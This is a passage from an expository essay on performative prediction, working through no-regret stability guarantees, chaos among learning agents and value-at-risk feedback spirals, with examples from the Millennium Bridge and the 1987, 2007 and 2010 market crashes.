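3. This replacement introduces an error in every round, but the learner had fixed θ_t before z_t arrived, so the error is zero on average whatever happened earlier. The errors therefore cancel in expectation. (Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence.)
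4. What remains is the learner's average loss on the actual data minus the rival's. By the definition of regret, this is at most regret divided by T.

The proof never compares the data from one model with the data from another, so it works whether the distribution map is smooth, steep or discontinuous. It relies mainly on older bounds from no-regret learning, which hold even when an opponent sees each model and then chooses data to make it perform badly. Data from a market that reacts to forecasts is usually less adversarial than that.

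With many learners, the same steps apply to each in turn, because a change in the other learners' models is another reason for the data to change. The result doesn't depend on how many learners there are. But the mixture is now over whole rounds, so each learner's model is always paired with the models the others used in the same round. If learners drew independently from their own past models, they would create combinations that never occurred, which the theorem doesn't cover. So for rival companies, the stable mixture is better read as a description of their shared history than as something they could deploy.

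The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. For gradient descent on a convex loss, one whose graph never curves downwards, the bound on the stability gap is 1.5GW/√T after T deployments, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and W is the greatest distance between two permitted models. If G times W is 1, bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, or more than 400 years of weekly retraining. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) found a much faster method for one learner. It uses the slope of the loss after each deployment to discard part of the range of possible models, then computes the mixture's weights offline. The number of deployments grows with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required, and they prove that at high accuracy no method can do much better. This is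 a great improvement for a model with a dozen parameters but no help for one with billions, whereas the gradient-descent bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

### Stable forecasts, unstable outcomes

The zero-or-one example from the previous section shows what the guarantee does not cover. In the school version, pupils get extra help if their forecast is one half or less, and they graduate only if they get that help. The table compares two learners that retrain with squared error. One refits to the latest outcome only, while the other refits to all past outcomes, so its forecast is their average.

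| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast fitted to the latest outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast fitted to all past outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Outcome, with either learner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first learner is off by 1 every time, so its average loss is 1. A constant forecast of one half would have had an average loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes. The even mixture of 0 and 1 is therefore far from stable, and the theorem doesn't apply to this learner because its regret grows by 3/4 every round. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to "retraining", by which they mean the second kind, on the entire history. A developer who discards old data as out of date, which is natural in a changing market, has no such guarantee.

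The second learner's average loss falls from 0.444 after ten rounds to 0.275 after a hundred and 0.253 after a thousand, against 0.25 for the best fixed forecast. Its mixture comes arbitrarily close to stable. But this improves only the forecaster's score. The outcomes alternate between 1 and 0 forever, just as they do with the first learner.

Deploying the mixture doesn't make outcomes steady either. Suppose the school tosses a coin for each pupil and forecasts either 0.50 or 0.51. The stability gap is about 0.005, but the coin toss determines who gets help and therefore who graduates. Replacing the two forecasts with their mean, 0.505, is worse, because every pupil then goes without help and fails. Farina and Perdomo show that when influence is weak enough that εβ/γ is at most one, the mean of a mixture found by their faster method is itself a stable model. Above that level, the randomness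 may be necessary for stability.

Another weakness is that a self-fulfilling loop can be technically stable even when most people would say it has run away. In the earlier table, each of the twelve forecasters raises the outcome by 0.1 per unit of forecast. If forecasts must lie between 0 and 1,000 and start at 60, plain retraining reaches the ceiling on the eighth refit, while refitting on all past data takes about 700 rounds. The outcome is then 1,250, so every forecast is 250 too low, but no permitted forecast would do better on those data. The models are therefore performatively stable, and the learners have negligible regret in the long run.

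Farina and Perdomo define a runaway loop as one in which developers keep replacing their models because each fits the newest data badly. No-regret learning removes most of the incentive to do that. This is useful, but it doesn't limit how far prices move or how often they reverse, so prices can still swing widely without a runaway loop in this sense.

### Low regret and chaos

The regret theorem is compatible with the chaos that Piliouras and Yu proved for large groups because the two results rest on different assumptions. Standard regret bounds for gradient descent keep the group of learners fixed and let the learning rate shrink over the rounds, whereas the chaos theorem keeps the rate fixed and enlarges the group. In Piliouras and Yu's example, a shrinking rate would eventually become small enough for the swings to die out. If the rate were inversely proportional to the square root of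 the number of rounds, a group with ten times the influence would need about a hundred times as many rounds to reach that point.

At a fixed learning rate, regret need not vanish. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), whose method Piliouras and Yu adapted, gives an exact formula for drivers who learn which route to take. Their average regret approaches the suitably scaled total number of drivers times the long-run average of the squared distance between the traffic split and its equilibrium. Average regret therefore stays above zero if traffic keeps swinging. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the analysis to a wider family of learning rules and shows that traffic can be chaotic from day to day while its average over time converges to an exact equilibrium, so a planner who looked only at annual averages would miss the chaos.

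Even where regret remains, it can be a poor measure of the damage. In Piliouras and Yu's simulation with a collective influence of 14, let q be the distance of the group's common weight from its stable value of 0.7, and let q′ be the same distance for whichever model is under evaluation. The set-up then gives

loss = 473.5 + 10(q′ + 14q)²

Over the twenty rounds after the start, the learners' average loss is about 636. The best fixed model would have had a loss of about 614 on the same data, so regret is about 22 per round. If everyone had stayed at the stable point, the loss would have been 473.5. The swings therefore add about 162 per round to each learner's loss. Regret accounts for only 22 of this because the best fixed model is evaluated on data shaped by the same chaotic forecasts. Regret's share of the added loss falls as the group grows, and would be only about 2% at a collective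 influence of 100.

Monitoring each agent's regret in such a market could show that every agent does nearly as well as the best fixed model available, yet miss most of the losses their joint behaviour causes them.

### Agents that act over many steps

The theorem also needs a no-regret learner, which may not exist if the loss isn't convex. In their follow-up, Farina and Perdomo prove that some non-convex losses leave every mixture with a stability gap of at least 1/4. They use the loss 1 − (outcome − forecast)², which falls as the forecast gets further from the outcome. If the outcome always copies the forecast, the loss is always 1, but on the resulting data at least one of the constant forecasts 0 and 1 would have reduced it by at least 1/4. The example is artificial, but the neural networks that underlie today's AI agents also have non-convex losses, so the gradient-descent bounds don't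 cover them.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, even with simple policies, because the effects of successive choices multiply. Mandal demonstrates this with a "survival chain". At each stage, an agent chooses between a safe action and one that risks failure, and it earns a reward only if it survives every stage. The first action is the safe one in world A, and the second is the safe one in world B. Whatever policy the agent deploys, the environment becomes the world in which that policy does worse.

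Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action fails 20% of the time. An agent that picks evenly at each stage survives a stage with probability 0.9 and the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. No policy can do better, because the environment makes whichever action the policy favors the unsafe one. Now take a mixture of policies that lean slightly toward one action or the other, so that worlds A and B each occur half the time. At any one stage the two actions look equally good on average, and the mixture can be made as close to locally stable as we like, meaning that no slight change of policy is expected to improve the outcome.

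A large change does improve survival. An agent that always took the first action would survive with certainty in world A and with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, in world B. Its average over the two is about 55%, well above the deployed policies' 35%. (This comparison, like every test of stability, holds the worlds fixed. If the agent switched, it would end up in world B.) The same reasoning applies to any mixture. In either world, the average of "always first" and "always second" is 55%, so at least one of them must beat the deployed policies by 20 percentage points. Global stability is therefore impossible here, and a developer who retrained from scratch would always see a reason to switch.

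How much this matters depends on how far policies can alter the environment. Mandal measures that by the transition range r, the most that the probabilities of moving between situations can differ from some fixed reference. A simple learning rule brings the global gap down to at most r × discount × h³. The discount is the weight on a reward one step later, and h = 1/(1 − discount) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. This guarantee is weak because h is cubed. With a discount of 0.9 and r = 0.01, which means moving half a percentage point of probability, the bound is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10.

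The true floor may be far lower. Mandal proves that in some environments the gap can't fall below r × discount × h/8, or about 0.011 in this case. His environment has one hidden action that pays well when the agent uses it less than half the time and badly otherwise. The proof covers only agents with a limited number of trials, about 8,300 for 20 actions at r = 0.01, although he calls the floor unavoidable. An agent with more data might find the hidden action. The survival chain gives a floor that holds however much data the agent has, but it shrinks with the square of r, so it is much smaller than Mandal's when r is small.

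With several agents, the two kinds of stability can differ through ordinary competition alone, even if the environment doesn't respond. Mandal turns the survival chain into a game with fixed rules in which a second player decides which action is safe and profits when the first player fails. If the first player chooses evenly between the actions and the second commits to one world or the other with equal probability, the joint mixture is locally stable. Yet the first player would still see the same gain from always taking one action.

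Agents can achieve local stability by themselves. In Mandal's scheme, each agent adjusts its own policy, giving more weight to situations that it and the others reach, and the local gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The bound doesn't get worse as agents join, but rarely reached situations, which usually include market crashes, barely count towards it.

Stronger guarantees require games with more structure, such as the potential games that Sahitaj and colleagues studied. In these games, a stable equilibrium consists of one policy per agent, with no mixture. It is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the approximation is closer when the environment reacts less. For ordinary policy-gradient learning, they bound the largest gain any agent could get by switching policies, averaged over all rounds. At least one round must therefore be close to stable, but it may not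 be the last. Averaging the policies over time doesn't solve this, because the average is a new policy and the environment may respond to it differently.

One of their methods, independent natural policy gradient, does better. It scales each update by how much the update changes the agent's behaviour. With this method, the agents' latest policies converge to an exact stable equilibrium in the limit, though there is no general bound on how long that takes. It was also less sensitive to the feedback than plain policy gradient in simulations of congestion and of a game in which agents have to keep their distance from one another.

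## Endogenous risk and the value-at-risk spiral

Banks and investment funds forecast how far prices may swing as well as which way they will go. Many use the forecast of swings to decide how much they may hold, and their trading then changes the swings. Economists called the danger in this loop "endogenous risk" almost two decades before machine-learning researchers began to study performative prediction.

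In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) used the term "endogenous risk" for the risk from shocks that arise and grow inside a system. Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside it, such as a failed harvest or an earthquake. A crash can involve both. If bad news about profits justifies a 3% fall in share prices and forced selling turns it into a 10% fall, the other 7 percentage points are endogenous.

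Danielsson and Shin compare endogenous risk to poker and exogenous risk to roulette. A gambler can learn the odds of a roulette wheel from a long record of spins, because no bet changes where the ball lands. A record of poker hands is a poorer guide, because the other players respond to what the gambler does. Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk management treats markets as roulette. This error does little harm while traders hold varied views and positions, since their reactions mostly offset one another, but it matters when many hold the same position and react to the same price in the same way.

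### The Millennium Bridge

Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London. When it opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded on to it, and it soon swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. The bridge then closed for over 18 months. The designers had allowed for the weight of a crowd, but each walker also pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. If a thousand people walk at random, those pushes should cancel out.

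In Danielsson and Shin's account, a gust of wind moved London's Millennium Bridge, everyone on it adjusted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, and their combined push moved it further. A thousand people are very unlikely to fall into step by accident, but almost certain to do so if they all respond to the same movement. Arup, the bridge's engineers, later found in tests that the sway grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then much faster when ten more joined.

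The later paper *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed reports on almost 30 bridges and found little evidence that crowds had walked in step. The most definitive study put the share of people walking in step at only 20%. The paper concluded that walking in step results from the swaying rather than causing it.

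Their explanation starts with two people whose sideways pushes are equal and opposite. If the deck slides to the left while their feet are on it, one leg leans over further and pushes harder in the direction of the slide, while the other comes closer to upright and pushes less. The pushes no longer cancel, and the difference adds to the movement. On average, each walker feeds a little energy into the sway, while the bridge's own damping removes some. The sway starts to grow when the crowd passes

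critical number of walkers = damping of the bridge / average contribution of one walker

With this correction, the bridge is a better model for markets. Traders can destabilise a price without being identical or acting at the same instant, as long as there are enough of them and their reactions, on average, push the price in the direction it is already moving.

### How a risk limit becomes an order to sell

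Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a firm expects its portfolio to exceed only with a small stated probability. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% means that the firm expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. If daily price changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

VaR = 2.33 × volatility × position

Volatility here is the standard deviation of daily price changes, roughly the size of an ordinary day's move, and the position is the value of the firm's holdings. The factor is 2.33 because a quantity that follows a bell curve falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time.

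Managers and regulators both use VaR to limit what traders may hold. A simple limit requires VaR to be no higher than the firm's equity, meaning its assets minus its debts. Rearranged, that gives

largest position = equity / (2.33 × forecast volatility)

A firm that wants to earn as much as it can will hold the largest position allowed, so it borrows and buys when the volatility forecast falls and sells when the forecast rises.

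For example, a firm with equity of 10 and a volatility forecast of 2% can hold a position of up to 10/(2.33 × 0.02), or about 215, by borrowing 205. The price then falls by 1%, and the forecast rises to 3% because trading has also become more volatile in other ways. (A 1% fall is smaller than an ordinary day's move and would not raise the forecast by itself.) The firm loses 2.1, which leaves equity of 7.9 and a position of 212. The new limit is 7.9/(2.33 × 0.03), or about 112, so the firm has to sell 100, nearly half of what it holds.

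The new forecast matters more here than the loss. The firm would sell 72 if only the forecast changed, but 44 if it took the loss and the forecast stayed at 2%.

The next step depends on price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Suppose that every 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, and that the firm still sells at the old price.

| Turn | Price change | Volatility forecast | Equity | Position before trading | Position allowed | Sale |
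|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2% | 10 | – | 215 | – |
| 1 | −1% | 3% | 7.9 | 212 | 112 | 100 |
| 2 | −1% | 3% | 6.7 | 111 | 96 | 15 |
| 3 | −0.15% | 3% | 6.6 | 96 | 94 | 2 |

By the time this spiral dies out, the original 1% fall has grown to 2.2%, and the firm has lost a third of its equity and sold more than half of its position. If the second fall had also raised the forecast to 4%, the firm would have sold 39 in the second turn instead of 15. If seven such firms had held the same asset, together they would have sold 700 in the first turn and lowered the price by 7%. Each would then have lost slightly more on its remaining position than the equity it had left, so none would have survived.

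The general rule is simplest if the forecast stays fixed. The firm's leverage, its position divided by its equity, then has to stay at 1/(2.33 × volatility). After a small fall in price, restoring that ratio takes sales of (leverage − 1) times the loss, and those sales cause the next fall. Each turn therefore multiplies the fall by

price impact × (leverage − 1) × position

The next table applies this to firms that each have equity of 10, with the same price impact as before.

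| Volatility forecast | Leverage | Position of each firm | Multiplier, one firm | Multiplier, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.3 | 143 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 21.5 | 215 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 42.9 | 429 | 1.80 | 5.40 |

At a forecast of 2%, a firm that examined only its own sales would see their effect fade, but three such firms together are unstable. Halving the forecast roughly quadruples the multiplier, because leverage and position both double. The multiplier falls as losses shrink the positions, so even a severe spiral ends once the firms have little left to sell.

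A cap on leverage can cause a spiral without any forecast of volatility. Danielsson's lecture notes *Endogenous Risk* (2025) describe a bank that may hold assets worth at most five times its equity and owns 100 shares at $10. If the price falls to $9, the bank's equity halves from $200 to $100, and it has to sell 44 shares to stay within the cap. If each share sold lowers the price by 0.1%, the bank ends up selling 57 shares and the price settles at $8.49.

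### Volatility as a fixed point

In the arithmetic above, the volatility forecasts were given. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand built a model in which the market determines them. They presented it in *Balance sheet capacity and endogenous risk* (2011) and explained its implications in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2013).

The financial institutions in the model are risk-neutral, which means that they care about expected profit and not at all about risk. Any caution they show must therefore come from their VaR limit. Let V be their total capital and σ (sigma) the volatility. At the limit,

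institutions' holding = V/(ασ)

where α takes the place of the 2.33 above. The other participants are value investors, such as pension funds and private savers, who buy when the price P is below what they think the asset is worth and sell when it is above. Their demand is

(δ/σ²) × (z − ln P)

Here z is the logarithm of their valuation, which changes randomly with news, and δ (delta) sets the size of the group. They trade less aggressively when prices are volatile because of the division by σ².

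Whatever the institutions hold, the value investors must have sold to them. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for the price gives

ln P = z + σV/(αδ)

The price is thus the value investors' valuation plus a premium that results from the institutions' buying.

Suppose good news raises z. The price rises, the institutions make money, and V goes up. That changes the premium, which changes the price again. How far depends on σ, but σ is itself a measure of how far prices move. The institutions need a belief about σ to set their positions, and their positions help to determine the true σ. In equilibrium the two agree, so volatility is a fixed point of beliefs, much as a forecast that comes true is a fixed point of the market's response. These institutions already know how the market works, whereas a developer who retrains has only past data. The solution is

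σ = fundamental volatility × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w), with w = α²δ/V

Fundamental volatility is what the news would cause by itself. Ei is the exponential integral, a standard mathematical function, and w compares the size of the value investors with the institutions' capital. Danielsson and colleagues set α at 5, δ at 0.5 and fundamental volatility at 40% a year, which gives these values:

| Institutions' capital, V | Volatility, σ | V × σ |
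|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 40% | near 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 9.3 | 40% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 21% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 11% | 2.3 |

The premium is proportional to the last column. When capital is below about 9.3, the premium grows with capital. In that range, bad news lowers the price through z and lowers it again because the institutions lose capital and sell, which shrinks the premium. Volatility therefore exceeds its fundamental level.

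When capital is above 9.3, the premium moves the other way. The institutions still sell after a loss, but volatility rises so steeply that value investors want a larger premium for taking the other side. The larger premium offsets part of the bad news, so volatility is below its fundamental level. Danielsson and colleagues describe well-capitalised institutions as a buffer that absorbs risk, though in these equations this effect also depends on how value investors respond to volatility.

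The model offers an explanation for newspaper reports that "risk aversion" has suddenly risen. Danielsson and colleagues point out that it would be odd for everyone to become timid on the same day and bold again soon afterwards. In the model, nobody's taste for risk changes, but the value-at-risk limit becomes more restrictive after a loss, so institutions sell as though they had become afraid.

Low capital raises volatility less than the paper's word "dramatically" suggests. The factor w × e^(−w) × Ei(w) never exceeds 1.48, so the loop raises volatility at most about 50% above its fundamental level. Volatility differs much more between calm and crisis, rising from 11% to 59% when capital drops from 20 to 4.

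Mizrach (2013), in *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, asked whether even that change is big enough to explain the financial crisis of 2007–09, which began in the fairly small market for subprime mortgages. He examined two investment banks, Bear Stearns, which collapsed, and Goldman Sachs, which survived. VaR showed no trend at either bank until the crisis was well under way, and the limit doesn't seem to have constrained Bear Stearns until it began to shed assets in the summer of 2007. Mizrach considered this consistent with the model, but thought a full explanation would also have to include assets kept off the balance sheet, assets without a market price, crowded trades and the sudden loss of short-term funding.

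A shared limit can also link unrelated assets. Suppose the firm with equity of 10 holds two assets with independent price movements and volatilities of 2%. Independent losses rarely coincide, so the limit allows about 152 of each. The first asset then falls by 2% while the second doesn't move. The firm's equity drops to 7, and the limit now allows only 106 of each, so the firm sells 43 of the asset that fell and 46 of the one that didn't.

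If those sales lower both prices, the two assets will fall together in the firm's data. Once its forecasts treat them as perfectly correlated, the limit allows only 75 of each, and the firm has to sell another 31 of each. Diversification stops reducing the firm's risk when the firm most needs it to, and updating the forecasts to reflect this causes more selling.

Danielsson and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of their model with two unrelated assets. The correlation between the assets is low when the institutions have ample capital and rises as they lose it. In one simulation, the price of one asset climbed steeply for the first few years while the other held steady. In the fourth year, a shock to the first asset sharply raised the correlation, and the price of the second asset fell as well.

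### Why calm measurements mislead

A long calm lowers the volatility forecast, which permits larger positions that make the next spiral worse. Positions are also more sensitive to the forecast when it is low. With equity of 10, a rise in forecast volatility from 3% to 3.5% requires sales of about 20, while a rise from 1% to 1.5% requires sales of 143. Aymanns and Farmer (2014) found this effect in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, which models banks that estimate VaR from a moving average of past returns. When perceived risk is low and leverage is high, a small change in perceived risk leads to a large change in the banks' target leverage.

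*Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea in a model with one bank and one fund. The bank estimates volatility from past returns and adjusts its borrowing to match. The fund doesn't borrow, and it tends to buy when the price is below fundamental value and sell when it is above, with some random variation. Depending on the parameters, the market settles, goes through cycles and chaos, or becomes unstable altogether.

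When its parameters are roughly matched to data, the model falls in the middle range. Prices and leverage rise slowly for years while volatility stays low, then the market crashes, and the pattern repeats about every 10 to 15 years. In Aymanns and Farmer's version, cycles occur even without an outside shock. The calm is then a phase of the loop, and a forecaster can't use data from it to foresee the crash without also modeling what the bank is doing.

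The historical evidence is mixed. Aymanns and colleagues show that the leverage of US securities dealers rose for several years before 2007 as expected volatility fell, and that the dealers then halved their leverage within one quarter. They call this evidence anecdotal and their fitting of the model crude. Mizrach, using company accounts, found that the leverage of investment banks as a whole showed no upward trend before the crisis and was higher in the 1980s than in the 2000s. He found a rise only among the five largest banks, after 2004.

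Standard risk models can be accurate on almost every day and still fail in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that it may be harmless to treat risk as exogenous on 99.9% of trading days. On the remaining days, the limits bind, institutions sell the same assets together, and prices move in ways not seen in the earlier data. Such models therefore tend to underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it during one, and the overestimate leads to further selling.

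The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was an extreme case. According to Danielsson, its 1998 VaR figures implied a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ that it would lose all its capital within a year. In the first three weeks of September 1998, its equity fell from $2.3 billion to $600 million, and the Federal Reserve organised a rescue. Other funds and several large banks had copied its trades. When some of them began to sell, they lowered the prices of the fund's holdings. Lenders then demanded more collateral, which forced further sales.

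*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) applies the argument to AI. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in detail from the last, so a program that learns from data has very few examples. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be excellent at measuring exogenous risk, for which data are plentiful, and much less reliable on endogenous risk, which becomes visible only under extreme stress.

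### October 1987, August 2007 and May 2010

Researchers have traced at least three sudden market falls partly to loops of this kind. The traders and programs involved followed fixed rules or statistical models, and none were today's AI agents. A risk limit is among the suspected triggers only for the 2007 fall, so the episodes are better evidence that mechanical trading rules can amplify price moves than for the VaR model in particular.

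On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%, according to newspaper reports cited in Nygaard (2020), *Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash*. Many fund managers had been using portfolio insurance, a strategy that imitates a put option. A put protects its owner against a fall in prices by giving the right to sell at a fixed price. Exchanges offered puts only for well-established markets and fairly short periods, so the managers instead sold some of their holdings whenever prices fell and bought back when prices rose. This works for a fund that is small compared with the market.

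Danielsson and Shin put the funds covered by portfolio insurance in 1987 at around $100 billion, while Danielsson's later notes give $60–90 billion. Both describe the total as about 3% of the market. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, prices fell by about 10%. The insurers' formulas called for sales of $12 billion, but they sold only $4 billion, and many traded once a day, at the opening, based on the previous day's close. This left a large backlog of selling for Monday morning. The official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), attributed the size and speed of the fall to portfolio insurance and similar techniques.

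Danielsson's notes include a simulation of how such a loop can stay hidden. An asset starts at $100, and an insurer imitates a put with a strike price of $90 over nine weeks. The simulation applies the same outside shocks with and without feedback, meaning the effect of the insurer's trades on the price. For six weeks the two prices stay within $6 of each other, and the price with feedback is sometimes higher. In the seventh week, a shock of −8.5% lowers the price from $90 to $82 without feedback and from $90 to $53 with it. The price with feedback ends near $25. The numbers are illustrative, but an observer with only the first six weeks of prices would have had little reason to suspect a loop.

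There are good reasons to doubt that portfolio insurance explains the whole crash. It covered only three percent of the market, and stock markets also fell heavily in countries where the strategy was rare. Danielsson and Shin reply that the three percent figure leaves out informal versions, such as standing orders to sell if the price drops below a set level. The task force's conclusions were also controversial. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where traders bought and sold the index futures that insurers used, appointed its own committee of inquiry under the economist Merton Miller. Culp, a policy analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, drew on that committee's report to attack the task force's proposals. Daily price data from before the crash would not have helped anyone foresee it. Gould (1988), in testimony after the crash, described volatility from 1983 to 1986 as moderate to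 low.

The losses of August 2007 were confined to a narrower group. In the week of 6 August, some of the most successful quantitative equity funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, reported record losses. According to press reports at the time, one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they bet on some shares and against others in roughly equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. This did not protect them against moves in the shares they had in common.

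Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly. The cause may have been a decision to reduce risk or a margin call, which is a lender's demand for more collateral. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has bet against, which moves prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds then lose money and come under pressure to close their own positions.

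Khandani and Lo inferred this from simulations of simple strategies that such funds might use, and presented it as a hypothesis. In a follow-up with transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated a short unwinding to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and a longer one to 6 August, from the opening until 1 pm. They found signs that funds had been reducing their leverage since July, and reported that the unwinding continued until the end of the year. They partly blamed market makers, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, for temporarily withdrawing capital from 8 August. With fewer firms willing to take the other side, the same sale would have moved prices further.

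The Flash Crash took minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index was briefly down almost 1,000 points for the day, about 9%, then recovered most of the loss. The official report, by two US regulators, focuses on a large investor's order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A program carried out the order by selling at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

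*Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) explains how a program that sells in proportion to trading volume could form a feedback loop. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, who hold contracts only briefly. When no long-term investor appeared, they sold the contracts to one another, which raised volume and caused the program to sell more. If the program sells at 9% of trading volume, its sales grow from one minute to the next when each contract it sells leads to more than eleven trades. A monitor that checked only for sales triggered by falling prices would have missed this loop, because the sales were triggered by volume.

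Danielsson and colleagues call this a possible scenario and leave open whether the official account is accurate and complete. In their 2013 chapter, they wrote that the crash "almost certainly" had more complex causes. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. The two explanations are compatible, since his orders could have weakened the market before the volume loop enlarged the fall.

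## Whether the retraining loop and the crisis spiral are the same loop

The retraining loop and the value-at-risk spiral are different loops, although they follow the same arithmetic and a bank can be caught in both at once. The spiral moves prices while the risk forecast stays fixed, and retraining changes the forecast afterwards. In the clearest model that contains both, the spiral is self-fulfilling and retraining is self-defeating.

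### The case for a single loop

A firm under a VaR limit acts on a volatility forecast, and its trades move prices. The firm then re-estimates volatility from the new prices and uses the estimate to set its next position. In performative prediction terms, the forecast is the model θ, the returns that follow when firms hold the positions θ allows are the data D(θ), and re-estimating volatility is retraining.

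The two loops also have matching fixed points. A volatility forecast is performatively stable if the market is exactly as volatile as forecast after firms act on it. Danielsson and colleagues solve for such a forecast directly. They suggest basing forecasts on recent returns, but only as a possible extension. *Performative Market Making* (2025) applies the same idea to dealers who quote prices to buyers and sellers, and shows that a strategy exists that re-optimising would not change.

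Both loops also have a gain. In the spiral, the gain is how much further the price falls because of the sales that follow a 1% fall.

### How much a settling loop can amplify

Call the gain r, and suppose that bad news lowers a price by 1%. Forced sales lower it by a further r%, the sales after that by r²%, and so on. The total fall is M = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … Everything after the first term is r times the whole sum, so M = 1 + rM, which gives

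M = 1/(1 − r)

| Gain r | Multiplier M | Rounds until the total is within 10% of its final value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 |

The resting point of the simple forecasting loop, 50/(1 − s), already contained this multiplier.

A theorem that guarantees r < 1 therefore puts little limit on the size of a crash. At r = 0.9 the loop settles, but only after a 1% fall has become a 10% fall. Small errors in measuring r also matter a lot when r is close to one, since the multiplier, 1/(1 − r), doubles between r = 0.90 and r = 0.95. The formula no longer applies when r is above one. At r = 1.2 it gives −5, while the sum grows without bound.

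### One loop inside the other

Mazzarisi, Lillo and Marmi (2018), in *When panic makes you blind*, built a model with both loops running at different speeds. Banks trade often, perhaps daily, to keep their leverage on target. They update their risk forecasts, and with them the target, less often, perhaps monthly. In the simplest version, with one bank and one asset, the gain of the fast loop is

r = (leverage − 1)/liquidity

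With a liquidity of 100, selling 1% of the bank's holdings lowers the price by 0.01%. If the bank rebalances very often, the paper's formula for the volatility it will measure over the whole period simplifies to

measured volatility = outside volatility/(1 − r)

The multiplier of the spiral is thus built into the data on which the bank retrains.

If outside volatility is 0.5%, liquidity is 100 and the bank uses a 5% VaR, for which the factor in the limit is 1.64, the stable forecast is 1.1%. At that forecast, the limit allows a leverage of about 55, which makes r about 0.54 and the multiplier 2.2. Multiplying the outside volatility by 2.2 gives 1.1%, which matches the forecast. The forecast is exactly right, but more than half of the volatility in it comes from the bank's own trading, so an accurate forecast includes the amplification and does not remove it.

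If the bank starts with a forecast of 1.2% and retrains on the latest period alone, its forecasts run 1.20, 1.00, 1.26, 0.95, 1.35, 0.90 and 1.52%. A high forecast lowers leverage, which weakens the spiral, so the market turns out calmer than forecast. The bank then lowers its forecast and borrows more, and the market turns out more volatile. If the bank instead gives its old estimate of variance a weight of 0.4, its forecasts run 1.20, 1.08 and 1.10% and settle.

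Write ω (omega) for the weight on the old estimate. Near the stable point, and for a large liquidity value, the gain of the retraining loop is approximately

ω − (1 − ω) × r/(1 − r)

This stays above −1 only if r is below (1 + ω)/2. The spiral settles for any r below one, but a bank without memory starts to swing once r passes about one half. The two loops have different thresholds as well as opposite signs.

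In the full version of the model, with 30 banks and 60 assets, Mazzarisi and colleagues found that loosening the limit slightly could push the system across the retraining threshold. With a weight of 0.1 on old estimates, raising the VaR probability from 5% to 6% replaced the stable point with cycles, and raising it to 7–8% led towards chaos.

Their equation for trading assumes that the bank already holds the position its new forecast allows, so it omits the sale needed to get there. That sale matters in a crisis. In the earlier example it took a third of the firm's position, and a sale that large lowers the price and raises the next measurement of volatility. Retraining can therefore be self-fulfilling while firms are still selling and self-defeating once they have finished. A firm that updates its forecast hourly is more likely to update during the selling than one that updates monthly.

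Other work on bank leverage also distinguishes the two loops. *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (2026) attributes the positive feedback between leverage and prices to banks that trade to maintain a target leverage. *Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks* (2021) treats estimating risk from historical data as an additional feedback.

### The same forecast with less capital

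A VaR limit violates the basic theory's assumption that the same model always produces the same data, because the limit depends on equity as well as on the forecast. With a forecast of 2%, a firm with equity of 10 can hold a position of 215, but only about 170 after a loss has cut its equity to 7.9. Predicting what the market will do therefore requires knowing the firm's past losses as well as its current model.

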